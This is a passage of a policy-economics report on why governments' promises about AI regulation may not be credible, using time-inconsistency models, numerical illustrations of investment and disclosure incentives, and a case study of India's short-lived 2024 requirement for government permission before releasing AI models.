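# Credibility and time inconsistency in national commitments on AI safety regulation

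## Why a government may not keep its promise about AI rules

Some governments promise AI developers few or no binding duties, an approach commonly called a light-touch regime, while others promise strict duties that will begin on a stated date. Firms plan around these promises years ahead, when they decide where to put a data centre, how many people to hire for safety testing, or whether to sell in a country at all. The promises have often not lasted as long as the plans. In the United States, the Biden administration issued an executive order in 2023 that directed federal agencies to develop AI governance standards, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025 and adopted a "light touch" posture (Hoover Institution, 2026). In June 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cited a Politico report that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation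 now thought his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

A competent government acting in good faith may still break a promise, because the policy that is best to announce today may no longer be best to carry out once others have acted on the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency. It can weaken a promise's credibility, which is the degree to which those affected expect the government to keep it. A firm has little reason to rely on a promise if it can work out that the government will later want to break it.

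### Flood plains, patents and inflation

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic statement of this problem. Its simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, but once houses are there, the best course is to pay for dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no dams. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can foresee that the government will protect the plain once it is full of houses, so they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees. Everyone has reasoned correctly, but the result is worse than an empty plain. A law against building there would have prevented it.

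Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise the inventor a temporary monopoly. Once it exists, letting everyone copy it is more efficient, so the government is tempted to withdraw the patent. If it did so every time, people would soon invent much less. Kydland and Prescott note that hardly anyone would seriously propose this for patents, where economists compare whole patent terms by their long-run effects. They complained that economic policymakers did the equivalent all the time.

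The contrast in their title is between a rule, which is a policy fixed in advance that the government cannot easily change case by case, and discretion, the freedom to choose whatever looks best at each moment. The algebra for two periods is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of private people, and S the welfare of society, on which everyone agrees. People choose x₁ before p₂ arrives, but with an eye to it. A government planning at the outset therefore wants the p₂ that satisfies

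∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + (∂x₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

When the second period comes, x₁ is history, and the government solves the same problem without the last term. The two answers agree only if the expected policy had no influence on x₁, or if x₁ made no difference to welfare. In the flood plain, the missing term is the houses. (Kydland and Prescott call the second answer the "consistent" policy, which can confuse a newcomer, since it is the worse one.)

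Their main application was inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned it into a small model that also covers reputation. A government can stimulate the economy for a while by creating more inflation than people expected, but inflation itself does harm. The cost in each period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is actual inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, a measures the harm and b the benefit of a surprise. If the government takes expectations as given, its best choice is π = b/a. People can do this sum too. They expect b/a, nobody is surprised, and the country puts up with inflation for nothing.

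If a = 1 and b = 2, discretion produces inflation of 2 and a cost of 2, while a binding rule of zero inflation produces a cost of 0. If the government breaks the rule while people still believe in it, the cost is −2, so the temptation to cheat is a gain of 2. But people will then distrust the government in the next period, which costs it 2. The government gives a later loss less weight than a present gain, so it multiplies that loss by a discount factor q, which is below 1. The threatened loss, 2q, is therefore always smaller than the temptation, and the promise of zero inflation is not credible.

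A milder promise can be credible. In the model, the lowest inflation that reputation alone can sustain is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight the government puts on the future. This is about 0.1 when q is 0.9 and about 0.67 when q is 0.5. The less a government values the future, the closer its credible promise is to what it would have done anyway. These figures assume that the punishment for breaking a promise lasts one period; a longer punishment would sustain lower inflation. Reputation also fails to sustain promises if everybody knows when the last round will be, and an administration with a known last day in office comes close to that situation.

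In each of these examples, the government makes an announcement, and households or firms act on it, often in ways they cannot undo. The government then chooses again, in circumstances that its announcement helped to create.

### The temptation in both directions

A government may promise light AI regulation to attract investment, then be tempted to break that promise once the investment has arrived. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "obsolescing bargain", and economists also call it hold-up. Before a company builds a data centre, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers good terms. Once the centre is built, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise the tax rate, reopen the agreement on land or electricity, or require the company to keep data in the country. The amounts at stake are large. The largest US cloud companies were expected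 to put about 2 percent of US GDP into AI capital spending in 2026, more than double the share at the height of the telecommunications boom. Some promises also last for decades. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators, and every Indian government until then will be able to reconsider it.

Kydland and Prescott had noticed the same thing in the oil industry. People who wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits argued, correctly, that the tax could not affect decisions already made. But companies that expected such taxes would search less for new oil.

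A finished AI model is like the data centre in that the developer has already spent the money to train it, so a later restriction on its release will not undo the model. But the government has less power over the developer in this case, because the developer may still be able to sell access in another country.

According to the World Bank, firms fear sudden changes in the rules rather than regulation itself, since they routinely invest in heavily regulated sectors. Firms that cannot predict the rules ask for higher returns, commit for shorter periods or stay out. This seems right, but it is general reasoning about investment, and the World Bank does not estimate how much AI investment countries have lost because of unpredictable rules.

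A government may be tempted to abandon strict rules for a different reason. Suppose a legislature passes safety duties that will start in two years, hoping that developers will use the time to prepare. Enforcement is easy if most of them do, but if few do, the government must fine much of the industry or take useful services off the market, and it may prefer to postpone the rules. Developers who foresee this will hesitate to pay for preparation. The problem is the same as in the flood plain example, where the houses correspond to unready firms and the levee to postponement.

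Firms may also leave. The World Bank considers this possibility credible even when no firm threatens to go, because customers who depend on one AI supplier would find it costly to switch to another. Although a company cannot move a data centre out of a country, it can stop providing a service there. So a country that hosts a lot of infrastructure will be more tempted to tighten its rules, while one that mostly buys AI from abroad will be more tempted to relax them. Many countries host some infrastructure and also buy some AI from abroad.

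Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator and a firm that is scaling up a risky technology, and find three ways the regulator's plan can fail. The firm may speed up or stop early to influence later rules, because it knows the regulator has not committed to anything. The regulator may learn enough about the firm to rule out the possibilities that had justified the original policy. Or the technology may have grown so far that the regulator no longer gains from carrying out the plan.

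### Other causes of a reversal

Many policy reversals have causes other than time inconsistency. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it is easy to see why citizens complain about a greedy despot, or about any government when their own goals conflict. Kydland and Prescott's surprising result was that problems arise even when all households are identical. Time inconsistency can occur without a greedy ruler, conflict among citizens, or new information. Three other causes of reversal each require one of these, or at least a change of mind among leaders.

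One reason is new information about risk. Bhutia, in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, connects the retreat from light regulation to cybersecurity fears about Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. If a government would have announced a different policy had it known about such cyber abilities, its reversal reflects learning.

Another reason is a change of government. The 2023 US order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the end of that requirement to political transition. Kydland and Prescott treat a new administration as a change in the goals of policy, and people revise their expectations as soon as it happens. An investor will therefore discount a promise before an election even if the current government intends to keep it.

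Disagreement within a government can look like a reversal even when nobody has changed their mind. One ministry may announce a policy and another act against it, or federal and state governments may adopt conflicting policies. According to the Hoover Institution, a December 2025 executive order in the United States sought to override state regulation of AI, while transparency and safety duties in California and New York took effect in 2026. Barro and Gordon suggest treating policymakers as shifting interest groups, which could include such disagreements, but they did not develop the idea.

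These causes call for different remedies. A government with a time-inconsistent policy would itself benefit from a binding commitment. Binding a successor whom voters chose for its different views is much harder to defend, and if the cause is new information, a binding commitment may do real damage. Three questions help to tell the causes apart, and this report will apply them to each national case.

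| Cause of the reversal | Did the government's aims change? | Did it learn something it could not have foreseen? | Would it have wanted to be bound when it made the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | No | No | Yes |
| New information | No | Yes | Only by a rule with room for such news |
| Change of government | Yes | Not necessarily | The old government perhaps |
| Disagreement within a government | It had no single set of aims | Not necessarily | One part of it, perhaps |

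These questions will seldom have clear answers. Aims can shift without an election. The World Bank credits active industry engagement with moving the European Union's approach towards innovation and competitiveness, which could be described as a change of aims or as a government giving way once enforcement came near. Ministers nearly always claim that they changed course because they learned something new. The fair test is whether a well-informed official could have predicted the news on the day of the promise, and the arrival of more capable models, as such, was predictable. Nobody can directly observe whether a government wanted to be bound. The best evidence is probably what it did at the time, such as putting the promise into a statute or keeping an easy way out, which would have made the promise much weaker.

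### Fixed rules for a moving technology

The obvious objection is that a government that never changes course on a fast-moving technology will end up wrong. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recalls that when the first steam trains ran, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the exploding pressure vessels. It concludes that the tools of AI governance should be at least as tentative as the goals. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports a related view from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that no past data exist for estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence and that policymakers should stay noncommittal. *Radical Optionality* weighs the danger of locking in poorly designed rules against the danger of waiting until the time for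 useful regulation has passed.

But a rule need not be constant. Kydland and Prescott noted in 1977 that a policy can depend on what people will observe later, and Barro and Gordon worked out an example. Suppose a is still 1, and the benefit of surprise inflation, b, is 1 in calm periods and 3 in emergencies, which are equally frequent. Discretion then gives inflation of 1 in calm periods and 3 in emergencies, while the ideal rule gives −1 and 1. Inflation is higher by 2 in emergencies in both cases, so the rule responds to events as much as discretion does. It removes only the average inflation that people had come to expect.

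Keeping the rule is hardest in calm periods, when the government must accept falling prices that it would rather avoid. Otherwise people will not believe that inflation will average what the rule promises. Similarly, a government regulating AI would have to refrain from sudden restrictions when the danger is doubtful, so that firms still trust it after it imposes them in a real emergency. In this model, reputation alone cannot sustain the ideal rule. The best rule it can sustain has higher average inflation but responds just as fully to changing conditions.

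Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a policy that needs no commitment. It is a speed limit that caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in from use and from the passage of time. They prove that, when the technology has finitely many possible levels, this is the only policy that gives the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to abandon. The result applies to a setting where the regulator's aims stay fixed and the firm makes no upfront investment that a later cap could leave stranded. The speed limit therefore addresses the worry about learning much better than the worry about data centres.

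*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI policies as provisional, with revision and rollback built in. Whether such a policy is a rule or discretion depends on how it is drafted. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, define discretion as the kind of rule that offers no guarantees about the government's future behaviour. A law that provides for review "as the technology develops" fits that definition unless it also specifies the relevant evidence, the body that will judge it and the notice that firms will receive.

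A legislature can list in advance the kinds of new information that would justify changing its AI rules, but only the kinds it has thought of. For everything else, it can at most fix the procedure for changing them. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and a slow process for changing them except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. In AI, several generations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, appear in two years. A government bound by such a delay would often have to rely on the emergency exception, and whoever could declare an emergency would keep most of the discretion over the rules.

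## A worked model of investment, safety spending and disclosure

Four small examples show what firms do when they doubt a government's promise. The figures are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Readers can think of the units as millions of dollars. The examples assume that firms and governments care only about their expected gains.

### Illustration 1: hold-up

A developer is considering building a data centre for 60. It cannot recover any of the money once it is spent. The project's value depends on the rules the government applies afterwards.

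| Rules after building | Worth to the firm | Firm's profit after paying 60 | Net gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Moderate | 70 | 10 | 28 |
| Strict | 50 | −10 | 35 |

Before the firm builds, the government's best plan is moderate rules. Under them, the firm makes a profit of 10, so it builds, and the public gains 28. Strict rules would bring the public more if the firm built, but it wouldn't, because it would have to pay 60 for something worth 50.

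Once the firm has built, it can't recover the 60 it spent. It will keep operating under strict rules because 50 is better than nothing. The government now prefers strict rules because 35 is more than 28 or 10. A firm that foresees this stays out, and the public gets 0. The firm builds too little because it foresees the government's later choice, which is also why people built too much in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

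Suppose instead that the firm is unsure. The government promises light rules, and the firm thinks there is a chance p that it will impose strict ones. The project's expected worth is

100(1 − p) + 50p = 100 − 50p.

Under a promise of light rules, the firm invests if the expected value is at least 60, so p, the probability that the government breaks its promise, must be 80% or less. Under a promise of moderate rules, the expected value is 70 − 20p, so p must be 50% or less. The firm can tolerate more doubt about a promise of light rules because it earns more if the government keeps it.

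The government, however, has more reason to break the light promise. Suppose a similar project comes up in every period, and one breach ends all later investment. Let q again be the government's discount factor. Keeping a moderate promise for ever is worth 28 + 28q + 28q² + ..., which equals 28/(1 − q). Breaking it brings 35 once and nothing afterwards. The government keeps the promise if

28/(1 − q) ≥ 35, so 1 − q ≤ 0.8, so q ≥ 0.2.

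For a light promise the condition is

10/(1 − q) ≥ 35, so 1 − q ≤ 10/35, so q ≥ 0.71, approximately.

A promise of lighter rules is harder to believe. A government with a discount factor of 0.5 can credibly promise moderate rules but not light ones, so a firm that lobbies for the lightest possible regime may win a promise it cannot rely on. Elections make this worse by lowering the government's effective discount factor. Suppose a government would weigh next year's gains at 0.95 if it were sure of staying in power. If it has a 30% chance of losing office and does not care what happens after that, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is high enough to make the moderate promise credible but not the light one.

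These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the public gains least under light rules. If the firm shared more of its profit, for example through taxes, so that the public gained 28 under light rules too, the light promise would be as credible as the moderate one. The second is that investors never return after a breach. If they eventually return, a government that breaks the light promise gains 25 at once and loses 10 for each period they stay away. Even a government that valued the future as much as the present would then break the promise unless investors stayed away for at least three periods. The moderate promise is more credible because a government that breaks it gains 7 and loses 28 in the next period alone.

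### Illustration 2: waiting

A legislature is considering a strict safety rule. A firm can prepare now at a cost of 10, or wait until the government confirms the rule and then prepare in a rush for 16. If p is the chance that the rule takes effect, waiting has an expected cost of 16p. The firm prepares early only if

16p > 10, so p > 62.5%.

If the chance of enforcement is 50%, preparing now costs 10 and waiting costs 8 on average. The difference of 2 is the option value of waiting, the gain from delaying an irreversible expense until the firm knows which rules will apply. Firms may therefore not prepare even when enforcement is more likely than not. If the government is certain to enforce the rule but has persuaded firms only that the chance is 60%, each firm will wait and end up spending 16 instead of 10.

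This sum applies to regime-specific safety spending, which pays off only under one set of rules, such as paperwork in the format of a particular law. General safety spending, such as security or testing, reduces risk whatever the rules are. Suppose spending the 10 early on general safety also brings the firm a benefit v, from having fewer accidents or attracting cautious customers, that it would miss by waiting. The net cost of acting early is then 10 − v, and the firm acts early if p is above (10 − v)/16. If v is 4, the threshold falls to 37.5%. If v is above 10, the firm spends the money early even if it expects no rule.

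Uncertainty about the rules therefore does not necessarily reduce general safety spending, and may lead a firm to move money from paperwork to security. But if uncertainty stops the whole project, as it did with the data centre, the firm will spend nothing on that project's safety.

Even a fully credible promise may not solve the problem of waiting if the promised policy varies with circumstances, as Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026) show in *Providing Certainty*. In their example, a government wants a firm to invest 6 immediately. The investment earns the firm 1 in each of two periods if made immediately, or 1 in total if made in the second period. The firm also gets a subsidy, which is equally likely to cost the government 1 or 2 per unit. Everyone learns the true cost in the second period.

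The government's cheapest plan is to pay 8 if subsidies turn out cheap and nothing if they turn out expensive. The average subsidy is 4, which together with earnings of 2 just covers the firm's cost of 6. But the firm would do better to wait and invest only if the subsidy is 8. Waiting lowers its earnings to 1, but half the time it would make 8 + 1 − 6 = 3, for an expected profit of 1.5 compared with 0 from investing now. To remove the reason to wait, the government has to promise 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one. The average subsidy is still 4, but a firm that waits for the higher subsidy now makes 5 + 1 − 6 = 0. The government's expected cost rises from 4 to 5.5.

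AI rules that respond to new evidence may therefore be right for the risk and still encourage firms to put off preparing, even if nobody doubts that the government will follow them. The result holds only if the government cannot tie the subsidy to the date of investment. If it could pay only those who invested early, the cheaper plan would work. An AI regulator that could verify which firms prepared early might be able to do something similar, for instance by charging them lower fees.

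Waiting can also be good for safety. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm that is unsure how dangerous its technology is may scale it up more slowly than the speed limit allows, because it cannot reverse a step and may still get bad news.

### Illustration 3: self-fulfilling delay

Now suppose there are many small firms with the same costs, and the government will enforce the rule on the start date only if at least 60% of them are ready. Otherwise it will postpone. Each firm's cost depends on its own choice and on what the government does:

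| | Government enforces | Government postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Firm prepared early | 10 | 10 |
| Firm did not prepare | 16 | 0 |

If each firm expects the others to prepare, it expects the government to enforce the rule. Preparing costs 10 and not preparing costs 16, so all the firms prepare and the government enforces the rule. If each firm expects the others not to prepare, it expects the government to postpone the rule. Preparing still costs 10 but not preparing costs nothing, so none of the firms prepare and the government postpones the rule.

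Both outcomes are equilibria, because no firm can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. They differ only in what firms believe about one another, since the law, the costs and the government's intentions are the same in both. By the calculation in the previous example, each firm prepares if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 62.5%. If a rumour lowered every firm's estimate from 70% to 60%, none would prepare, and the government would then postpone enforcement, which would make the rumour true.

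A large firm might be able to cause a postponement on its own, although small firms cannot. Suppose the government measures readiness by the share of users whose provider is ready. A developer with more than 40% of users can then force a postponement by not preparing. It pays 0 if it doesn't prepare and 10 if it does, so "all ready, enforced" is no longer an equilibrium. This version of the model is more worrying for frontier AI, which has few developers, than it would be for an industry of many small firms.

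*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1998) studies the same behaviour in environmental regulation, where a firm may refuse to invest to force the regulator to void a proposed rule. This reverses the data centre example, since the firm now exploits the government's position. The paper finds that an emissions tax alone may not solve the problem, but that tradeable permits can, even if firms never trade them. It is hard to see how to copy this for AI safety, because emissions are measured in tonnes and nobody has a comparable unit for the risk from a model.

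### Illustration 4: disclosure

A developer finds a flaw in its model. Reporting it is worth 5 to the firm, perhaps because the regulator helps with the repair or customers value candour. But the regulator may respond with a shutdown that costs the firm 40. If p is the chance of a shutdown, the firm gains 5 − 40p from reporting. It stays silent if

40p > 5, so p > 12.5%.

Firms hide information because the regulator would use it to impose harsher terms later, which economists call the ratchet effect. The regulator would like to promise leniency so that firms disclose flaws, but firms know that once it learns of a serious flaw, it would rather shut the system down.

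The firm has more reason to withhold serious flaws than minor ones. Suppose reporting a minor flaw brings a 5% chance of shutdown and reporting a serious flaw brings a 30% chance. The firm gains 5 − 2 = 3 by reporting the minor flaw but loses 12 − 5 = 7 by reporting the serious one, so it tells the regulator only about the minor flaw.

A regulator that can find flaws itself will also receive more reports. If it has a 10% chance of discovering the flaw and ordering a shutdown anyway, the firm's threshold rises by 10 points, from 12.5% to 22.5%, and the firm stays silent only if p is above that. A narrow promise to waive fines for firms that report also helps. Suppose 30 of the 40 is a fine and 10 is business lost during repairs. With the fine waived, the threshold rises from 12.5% to 50%. This promise is probably easier to believe than a general promise of leniency, because the regulator can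 keep it without leaving a dangerous system running.

People who work on AI policy describe similar incentives. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may hold back stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. Publishing only summaries protects a firm's public reputation, but regulators may still dislike what they learn. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours for firms that report, because firms may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress information. These are informed judgements about incentives and do not measure how much firms are hiding.

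A developer may also keep quiet about a danger because of its competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory with verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders, for example by letting them patch vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer from a warning that it is behind and speed up. Laboratories with the biggest leads lose most from this, and they stay silent most often.

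In this model, paying laboratories to report also makes their rivals speed up more often. Over a wide range of values, raising the total reward for reporting by 50% produces 50% more warnings and makes each warning 50% more likely to cause the rival to speed up, so the rival speeds up 2.25 times as often. Voluntary warnings are still guaranteed to reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, but outside payments can remove that guarantee. Allowing confidential reports alongside public warnings makes the rival less likely to react to each public warning. Laboratories still fear a shutdown, however, because the regulator may well read the confidential reports.

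### When weak rules backfire

The four examples use only the labels "strict" and "light". In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask who should have to meet a safety standard and how high it should be. One company develops a general-purpose model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a use such as medicine and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. The government may set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company or both.

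In the simplest version, each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 1, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the two companies achieved without any rule. The general developer contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist adds all 0.49 and earns 0.245 − 0.2401, or almost nothing, while the general developer earns 0.245. By the same formulas, a floor of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38. A floor below 0.375 would change nothing, because the general developer would then earn more by contributing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both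 companies receive some of the revenue, some floor on the specialist below the unregulated level will reduce safety.

Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Safety doubles, and both companies earn a third more than without regulation. An informal agreement could not have achieved this, because once the general developer had added its 0.5, the specialist would have stopped at 0.75, where its own profit is highest, and the general developer would have earned only 0.125. Regulation here enforces the companies' promises to each other. It acts as a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes or prevents breaking a promise. This may help explain why some developers ask for regulation.

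The benefit depends on the government's own credibility. Laufer and colleagues assume that the government enforces the floors strictly. Suppose instead that the general developer has to meet its floor first, and the government may later postpone the specialist's floor. The general developer earns 0.25 if the government enforces the specialist's floor and 0.125 if it postpones it. The general developer prefers this regime to no regulation only if the chance of postponement is below 50%. A developer that wants rules as a commitment device therefore has reason to oppose them if it expects the government to postpone the other developer's floor after it has met its own.

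The results also assume that customers pay for safety. The simple version counts the benefits of safety only as revenue, so it leaves out harm to outsiders. The backfiring occurs because the order of play and the shared revenue let the general developer leave the work to someone else. In a related model with several competing specialists, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, likewise finds that the upstream company may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of what it adds. In that model, competition pushes the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

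### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society and count only their own share of any harm. The standard economic remedy is a tax equal to the damage. If developers pay after the harm occurs, the optimists among them expect to pay little, so they release too much. If they pay in advance, the regulator has to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, which it cannot observe. Asking developers what they believe does not help, because they can lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

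The proposed solution has two stages. The regulator first either approves the system for everyone or limits it to a test of a certain size. After seeing the results, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this gives the best possible outcome for society even if limited liability protects developers from paying for very large damage.

The regulator in this model makes no binding promise. It chooses what to do in the second stage, after the test results come in, and society would not gain from fixing that choice in advance. The model avoids time inconsistency largely because of its assumptions. The developer has already designed its system when the model begins, so fear of a later withdrawal cannot discourage it from building one. The test results are also public, so the developer cannot hide a flaw.

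If the developer had to pay for the system first, the hold-up problem could return. Suppose a model costs 60 to train and is worth 100 with approval and nothing without it. The developer will train it only if it thinks the chance of approval is at least 60%. A regulator that tended to become more cautious after seeing a finished model would deter some developers from training models that society would have wanted. Two-stage approval deals well with uncertainty about risk, but the developer still needs some idea of the second-stage standard.

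### Earlier models of pledges and inspectors

Before these papers, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled developers racing for a large prize. Safe development costs more and takes longer, but unsafe development may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the result depends on the chance of disaster. Below about 33%, the racers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above about 78%, they choose safety without being told to. Between those figures, the group would do better if everyone developed safely, but each developer has an incentive to develop unsafely.

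Punishing all unsafe development helps in the middle zone but does harm in the low-risk one, and a regulator may not know which zone it is in. Han and colleagues propose punishing only developers that pledge to be safe and then break the pledge. When the risk is low, developers decline to pledge and carry on developing. In the middle zone, pledges spread because developers gain no advantage by refusing to pledge. Those that pledge are safe only with others that have pledged, and race at full speed against any that have not.

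The scheme works only if others can detect a broken pledge and punish it effectively. When punishment is weak, some developers pledge and cheat. The case for accepting some risk-taking is also limited, because it counts only the racers' gains and losses. If a disaster hurt the public as well, society should accept unsafe development in fewer circumstances, and leaving the choice to volunteers would look worse.

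Someone has to keep checking AI companies, and *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a government that licenses private regulators to inspect them. Good inspection costs a regulator 1 unit, and companies see how much effort the regulator makes before they decide whether to act safely.

Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. A regulator that invests in good inspection deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. A regulator that does not invest loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying the 1.2 even when the regulator catches nobody, unless it misses a violation it should have found. A regulator that invests then makes 0.2 when companies are safe. One that does not invest attracts unsafe companies, misses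 them and gets nothing.

The remedy depends on companies responding to the regulators' effort and on the government being able to discover what regulators missed. Even then, some complacency appears in the simulations, because regulators can cut back once companies are safe out of habit. The government must also keep paying for inspections through long periods when inspectors find nothing wrong. Bova and colleagues treat those payments as fixed, but a real finance ministry would be tempted to cut them during such periods.

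## India: the 2024 permission advisory and its withdrawal

On 5 April 2023, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament in a written reply that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". Deccan Herald reported that he also acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, and said government agencies had begun to standardise responsible AI. Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* adds that a few days earlier the head of Zoho, an Indian software company, had written to the government asking for immediate regulation.

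This was a weak promise, because "not considering" describes only the present and Vaishnaw did not say how long it would hold. Around the same time, his ministry, MeitY, published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems" (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*). By August 2023, India's position had already swung between extremes, according to *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Mehra, 2023).

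### From deepfakes to a permission requirement

On 26 December 2023, MeitY sent an advisory on deepfakes and other prohibited content to intermediaries, the legal term for companies that store or transmit other people's content, such as internet providers, search engines and social networks. MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a reply to the upper house of parliament, lists the main directions. Companies had to tell users at registration and at every login which content the law prohibits, and to remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. MeitY warned that companies that failed to comply would lose their exemption from liability for what users post. None of the listed directions required a company to get approval for a product.

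A user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". According to the South China Morning Post, the user's screenshots showed that Gemini did not answer similarly when asked the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, said the incident violated Indian law. Google replied that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics.

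MeitY used the word "unreliable" soon afterwards in its next advisory, dated 1 March 2024. *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) required companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Companies had to comply immediately and report to MeitY within 15 days. A general election was approaching, and another clause barred them from letting their systems threaten the integrity of the electoral process.

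It is hard to see how a company could have complied with the permission clause. MeitY did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable". Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, notes that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory to establish that a model was reliable, and that MeitY had not explained how to apply for permission or what to submit. By Google's account, Gemini fell under the clause. Every other chatbot probably did too, since no developer could guarantee accurate answers. IPRMENTLAW (2024) made this point about the similar wording that MeitY later kept.

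A requirement that covers every product lets officials choose whom to pursue. The Internet Governance Project compared Gemini with Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched shortly before the advisory. Krutrim also gave inaccurate and invented answers but attracted much less attention.

### Narrowed in three days, replaced in two weeks

Start-ups objected immediately. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) reports that several complained the advisory "kills startups trying to build something in the field" and favoured giant corporations that could afford the extra testing and the approval process. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". TechCrunch's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches* reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it "a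 travesty". Other critics spoke of a "license-raj", after the permit system that once governed much of Indian industry.

On 4 March, both ministers publicly narrowed the advisory. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only "large" platforms needed permission and that start-ups did not. Vaishnaw told reporters that the advisory would apply to social media platforms but not to platforms working in healthcare or agriculture, and that it was not a "regulatory framework" (The Wire, 2024). The text sent to companies contained none of these exceptions.

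Chandrasekhar also described the permission process as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. Sinha asked which law allowed the government to offer such protection, and why start-ups should go without permission if it was a benefit.

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The companies' status reports were due the next day, according to Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*. Two law firms described the changes in detail, AZB & Partners in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) and JSA in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*.

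| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Needed for "under-testing / unreliable" models | Dropped |
| Status report to MeitY | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Label warning that output may be unreliable | Required before release | Kept |
| Consent pop-up telling users the same | Suggested | Kept, or an equivalent mechanism |
| Label or metadata on possible deepfakes and misinformation | Had to help identify synthetic content, or the user, company or first originator behind it | Kept, and widened to identify whoever later altered the content |
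| Unlawful content | Companies must not let users share content that breaks the IT Act or the intermediary rules | Kept, and widened to content that breaks any other law |
| Bias and threats to elections | Companies must not permit them | Kept |
| Start of compliance | Immediate | Immediate |

MeitY therefore removed the two duties that would have given it advance control over releases and a record of what each company had done. It kept almost everything else and broadened some of it. AZB & Partners noted that MeitY had not formally incorporated any of the ministers' assurances of 4 March, and JSA read the revised version as applying to all intermediaries and platforms. A start-up thus did not need permission, but formally it still had to label its model and tag synthetic content.

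### What an advisory can require

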